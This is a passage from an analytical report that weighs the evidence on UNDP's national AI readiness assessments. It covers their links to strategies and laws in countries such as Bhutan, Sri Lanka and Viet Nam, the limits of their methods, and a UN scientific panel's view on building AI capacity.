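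The minister's presence visibly connected UNESCO to the ministry that drafted the AI law, but UNESCO's report came out only six weeks before the vote, too late to have prompted the bill. UNESCO's advice overlapped with UNDP's, so a provision on safeguards could reflect either assessment or the government's own work. On 2 December, eight days before the vote, UNDP issued a press release about a wider report on AI and inequality between countries. The release cited the AILA in one paragraph and did not mention the bill.

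### Montenegro and Mongolia: no documented result

UNDP prepared Montenegro's assessment with the Ministry of Public Administration and published it in May 2025. UNDP's country office says the recommendations "are positioned to shape policies, infrastructure, and skills development", but UNDP does not name any measure that has resulted from the assessment.

Even the new data protection law that the assessors expected in Montenegro would be weak evidence of UNDP's influence, because the country has to make this change anyway to join the EU.

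UNDP does not connect Mongolia's August 2025 assessment to a later strategy, law or training programme. The government helped produce the assessment, which makes later use more likely but does not show that the government has used it.

### Support without a documented assessment

UNDP has also helped countries write strategies through the AI Sprint without publishing an assessment first. In Mauritius, besides the consultation, it gave technical support for the National AI Strategy and a set of guidelines called FAIR, which the government has since launched. In Ghana and Zimbabwe, it helped with the strategies and trained the officials who would carry them out. UNDP does not mention an AILA in any of these three countries, though they could still be among the 26 countries in its total.

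These cases suggest that a government can get UNDP's help with a strategy without a full assessment. They also make it harder to judge what an assessment adds, because UNDP offers much the same support with or without one.

UNDP published an AILA for Ecuador in 2025 and later helped the country plan an AI regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. UNDP does not say whether the idea for the sandbox came from the assessment. It also names no policy that followed Malawi's assessment.

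### How strong is each link?

| Country | Assessment | Follow-up | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | Made in 2024; published January 2025 | National AI Strategy (2025), in its short-term phase; civil service survey and online training (2025) | Strong for the strategy, which cites the AIRA; weak for the training |
| Sri Lanka | Begun October 2023 | Draft strategy (July 2024), adoption unconfirmed; digital economy bill in preparation (June 2026) | Moderate for the draft, which cites the AIRA twice; none for the bill |
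| Guatemala | Begun October 2025; first results February 2026 | Strategy planned for 2026, completion unconfirmed | Clear in the plan, but no finished strategy to check |
| Viet Nam | Published April 2025 | Three laws passed in 2025, including an AI law in force since March 2026 | Weak; UNESCO gave similar advice |
| Ecuador | Published 2025 | Plan for a regulatory sandbox | Unclear |
| Montenegro | Published May 2025 | None that UNDP names | None |
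| Mongolia | Published August 2025 | None that UNDP names | None |
| Mauritius, Ghana, Zimbabwe | None documented | National strategies with UNDP support; training for officials in Ghana and Zimbabwe | Not applicable |

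## What do the assessments show together, and how reliable are they?

In July 2026 UNDP drew on its 26 completed assessments to argue that readiness is no longer only about preparing for AI, because governments already use it. The assessments are useful evidence of the problems governments run into, but much weaker evidence of how common those problems are or whether a country is improving. No independent evaluation of AILA appears to exist.

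### The argument of the synthesis

Assessors normally ask whether a country has the laws, data and skills to adopt AI. In *Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, UNDP starts from the AI that countries have already adopted and asks what is missing now.

UNDP says governments acquire AI through procurement, vendor platforms, infrastructure choices and programmes in particular sectors. In its February 2026 essay *Where the AI arc bends*, UNDP adds that public bodies rarely get AI as a separate product. It usually comes inside software they already use to process benefits, sort requests or review cases, and staff often don't recognise it as AI.

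If so, a government rarely decides to adopt AI at a single moment. A country's use of AI builds up from many small choices by different offices and companies, and a national strategy may influence few of them. Assessors who checked only for a strategy would miss much of what was happening.

UNDP therefore wants governments to use an assessment as a diagnosis. It wants assessors to identify which conditions have become "binding", meaning roughly that they hold a country back even when other things improve. If ministries cannot exchange records, for example, more computing power will do little for a system that needs data from several of them. UNDP also wants assessors to look for new risks and dependencies, and for the abilities a government needs to steer its use of AI.

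UNDP treats dependence on suppliers as a trade-off. An outside company can offer speed and expertise that a ministry lacks, but the arrangement also affects who can adapt the system and on what terms. *Seeing Around the Bend* says the practical goal for many countries is enough domestic capability to make their own choices while still relying on others. UNDP does not advise every country to build its own technology.

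UNDP contrasts two situations to show why the institutions around an AI system matter. In one, a country added AI forecasts to a long-standing advisory service for farmers, which already had good data, coordination between agencies and channels that people trusted. In the other, overstretched offices use AI to screen applications or clear backlogs. This may save time at first, but the people affected often cannot tell how a decision was made or how to challenge it. UNDP names no country and gives no measured results for either, so the examples illustrate its argument but do not test it.

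The essay also sets out four conditions for AI to improve people's lives: sound digital and data systems, integration into everyday work, ways for people to question decisions and have mistakes corrected, and effective cooperation between governments and companies. Governments often cannot finish the digital and data systems before starting on the other three conditions. By 2025 nearly half the world's countries had national systems for functions such as digital identity and payments, and public bodies are now adding AI to them.

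### Is unmanaged adoption the greater risk?

According to press coverage, the synthesis's main finding was that unmanaged adoption of AI is a greater risk than a lack of adoption. UNDP's summary does not make that comparison. The February essay comes closest, saying that in many places the risk is not exclusion from AI but "inclusion on unequal terms".

UNDP's figures show that exclusion is still a large problem. In early 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. High-income countries had about 50 times as many ChatGPT users as low-income ones.

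These figures count individual users, but the synthesis is mainly about institutions. A government can buy benefits software that contains AI even if few of its citizens have used a chatbot, so a country can have both too little adoption of AI and too little control over it. UNDP's summary gives no evidence of the harm that either causes, which would be needed to judge which is worse.

### Small States, Big Signals

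On the same day, UNDP published a second report, *Small States, Big Signals*, about eleven countries and territories. Its evidence came from workshops, meetings and country visits under UNDP's AI trust and safety programme, not from AILAs. UNDP's later review of work in Trinidad and Tobago has the same main title.

UNDP's central finding is that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI governance outside formal policy, when they buy a system, sign a contract or accept a software update. They often do this without clear guidance or an approval process. UNDP concludes that governments should build safeguards into these routines. Before it signs a contract, for instance, a purchasing office could settle who may override an automated decision and who must correct errors.

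Two of UNDP's country examples fit this finding. In Rwanda, trust and safety work showed that institutions needed to coordinate more clearly when an AI risk arises. In Trinidad and Tobago, procurement was a practical way to influence how organisations adopted AI.

UNDP also argues that small island states and other countries with few resources often run into problems that larger countries will face later. This is plausible for problems such as reliance on foreign suppliers. But a large country may have more specialists and more bargaining power, so its government could avoid some of these problems.

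The two reports reach similar conclusions from different activities, which gives those conclusions some support. But UNDP produced both reports and had already made the core argument in February, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

If purchasing decisions matter as much as these conclusions suggest, training the officials who make them may do more than writing another strategy. UNDP recommended such training to Bhutan, but Bhutan's strategy left it out.

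### Weaknesses in the evidence

UNDP carries out assessments where governments ask for them and where they fit its country programmes. Governments that ask are probably more interested in AI than most, so AI adoption may be further along in these countries than elsewhere. UNDP responds that the countries are not a representative sample and that it is looking for recurring patterns. This is a fair defence of the synthesis as a catalogue of problems, but the 26 assessments cannot be used to estimate what share of developing countries has a given problem.

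Outsiders can also do little to check the patterns. The synthesis contains no country-by-country review, and UNDP has published full reports for at least six countries, well short of 26. If governments are more willing to publish favourable reports, the published reports will make countries look better prepared than they are.

Another objection is that officials partly rate their own government. UNDP's 2023 note describes a questionnaire to help governments "self-evaluate" their readiness. Officials might overstate their ministry's progress to look competent, or understate it to attract funding.

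The way AI spreads, according to UNDP, makes this problem worse. Officials who do not know that their software contains AI cannot report it in a survey, so the survey will miss some of the use that the synthesis warns about. Contracts, software inventories and interviews with suppliers would be better evidence.

UNDP has partly answered the objection by also consulting people outside government and using expert advice and global indicators. Outside participants can challenge an official's optimism, but they are no more likely than officials to know what is inside a ministry's software.

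Governments also have a political interest in the results, which could discourage harsh findings. UNDP tells them that an AILA offers "political value" and can strengthen institutions' credibility. The ratings published so far are not obviously lenient, however, since Montenegro and Guatemala received low marks for ethics.

Some of the surveys are small. The one at Bhutan's workshop had just over 30 responses. UNDP calls its method qualitative, and some findings do not need a large sample. A few well-placed officials can reveal that two databases do not connect, and anyone can check whether a university offers a degree in data science. But 30 responses are too few to support precise percentages or scores to one decimal place.

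The change of pillars also makes older and newer assessments hard to compare. UNDP avoids this problem in the synthesis by not ranking countries or combining their scores. But to tell a government whether it has improved since an assessment under the old pillars, UNDP would have to score the country again on those pillars or rework the earlier evidence to fit the new ones.

UNDP also has an interest in what its assessors recommend. One of its programmes in Europe and Central Asia offered five kinds of support, two of which were assessments and help with drafting AI strategies, so an assessor who recommends a strategy may be creating work for UNDP. The assessors recommended a strategy even to Viet Nam, which already had one.

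In reply, UNDP describes the assessment as a way to foster a national dialogue without imposing a single model. The arrangement also has a practical advantage, because staff who have studied a country's problems can start helping sooner. The conflict of interest remains, but a reviewer with no role in the later support could check whether the recommendations follow from the evidence.

### What evaluators and researchers have found

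The closest thing to an evaluation of AILA is a study of UNDP's earlier digital work. In November 2023, the Independent Evaluation Office assessed UNDP's support for digital public services from 2015 to 2023, as summarised in UNDP (2023). The evaluators consulted 410 people, 70% of them from outside UNDP, and their evidence included 15 country case studies and in-depth studies. The study was too early to cover any assessment under the AILA name.

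The evaluators found that digital readiness assessments had helped governments identify gaps and write relevant policies. This is encouraging, since AILA has a similar purpose. But the finding takes up one sentence of the summary, which does not name the countries or policies involved.

The evaluators were more critical of UNDP's digital work in poorer countries. Many projects there stalled at the demonstration stage, and UNDP focused so much on immediate requests that it gave too little attention to regulation and to preparing institutions. UNDP achieved more in middle-income countries, particularly where its projects were part of wider reforms. The evaluators also found that countries lacked good ways to track whether people used new online services. If AILA follows the same pattern, the countries with the largest gaps will be the least able to act on its findings.

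Academic research gives some support to UNDP's choice of a qualitative method. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) reviewed existing measures of AI readiness and found that many draw on sources with missing African data. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index included only 16 African countries (29%), while the Oxford Insights index included 52. The paper recommends more targeted qualitative assessments that examine a country's laws and strategies alongside its economic circumstances. AILA does much of this, but it could have some of the same gaps because it uses global indicators.

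Other researchers question what readiness assessments cover. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that readiness depends on data practices, institutional incentives and power as well as on strategy documents. One of those studies describes "data cascades", in which data problems build up and damage an AI system used for high-stakes decisions. Another, from India, found that enthusiasm for AI can make automation seem legitimate even with little evidence that it works.

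This criticism applies to any assessment that relies on policies and workshops. Assessors can easily record that a ministry has a data policy, but they have a harder time finding out who gains from withholding the data, or whether a junior official could safely object to a system that a minister supports. UNDP's newer approach should bring assessors closer to answering these questions because it starts with the AI that people already use.

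### The UN scientific panel's view

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity (The Next Web, 2026). The panel did not evaluate AILA, but its November 2026 brief on building AI capacity is a useful comparison because it examines what countries need to benefit from AI.

Counts of computing power, AI models and people trained only partly measure a country's AI capacity, according to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A country also needs expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems. AILA covers most of these. The panel puts more emphasis than AILA does on testing how well systems work for the people who will use them.

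Such tests matter because, for example, AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A ministry could therefore buy a system that works well in English and find that it is unreliable, or less safe, for most citizens. Test questions written with native speakers would help reveal this before the system is in use. UNDP supports work on language data through the AI Sprint, but lists the Sprint separately from AILAs, so an assessment may not include such tests.

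The panel also thinks countries can gain AI capacity by using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, or building their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Countries can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully selected local data. A shortage of domestic hardware, like Bhutan's, may therefore be less of an obstacle than it appears.

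Data may be the harder constraint. Xinhua reported that the panel found data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. This finding supports the attention UNDP's assessors gave to fragmented data.

The panel is only partly an outside source, since it is also a UN body, and its neutrality is open to dispute. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that questions about how states should build AI capacity are political, and that a scientific mandate does not change this. AILA also involves political questions, because assessors have to decide what a country should be ready for before they can judge how ready it is.

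In a July report, the panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and found that few had been tested to see whether they work, according to The Next Web. UNDP often advises governments to adopt such frameworks. A government that does will still need to check whether the new rules change what its officials buy and how they use it.
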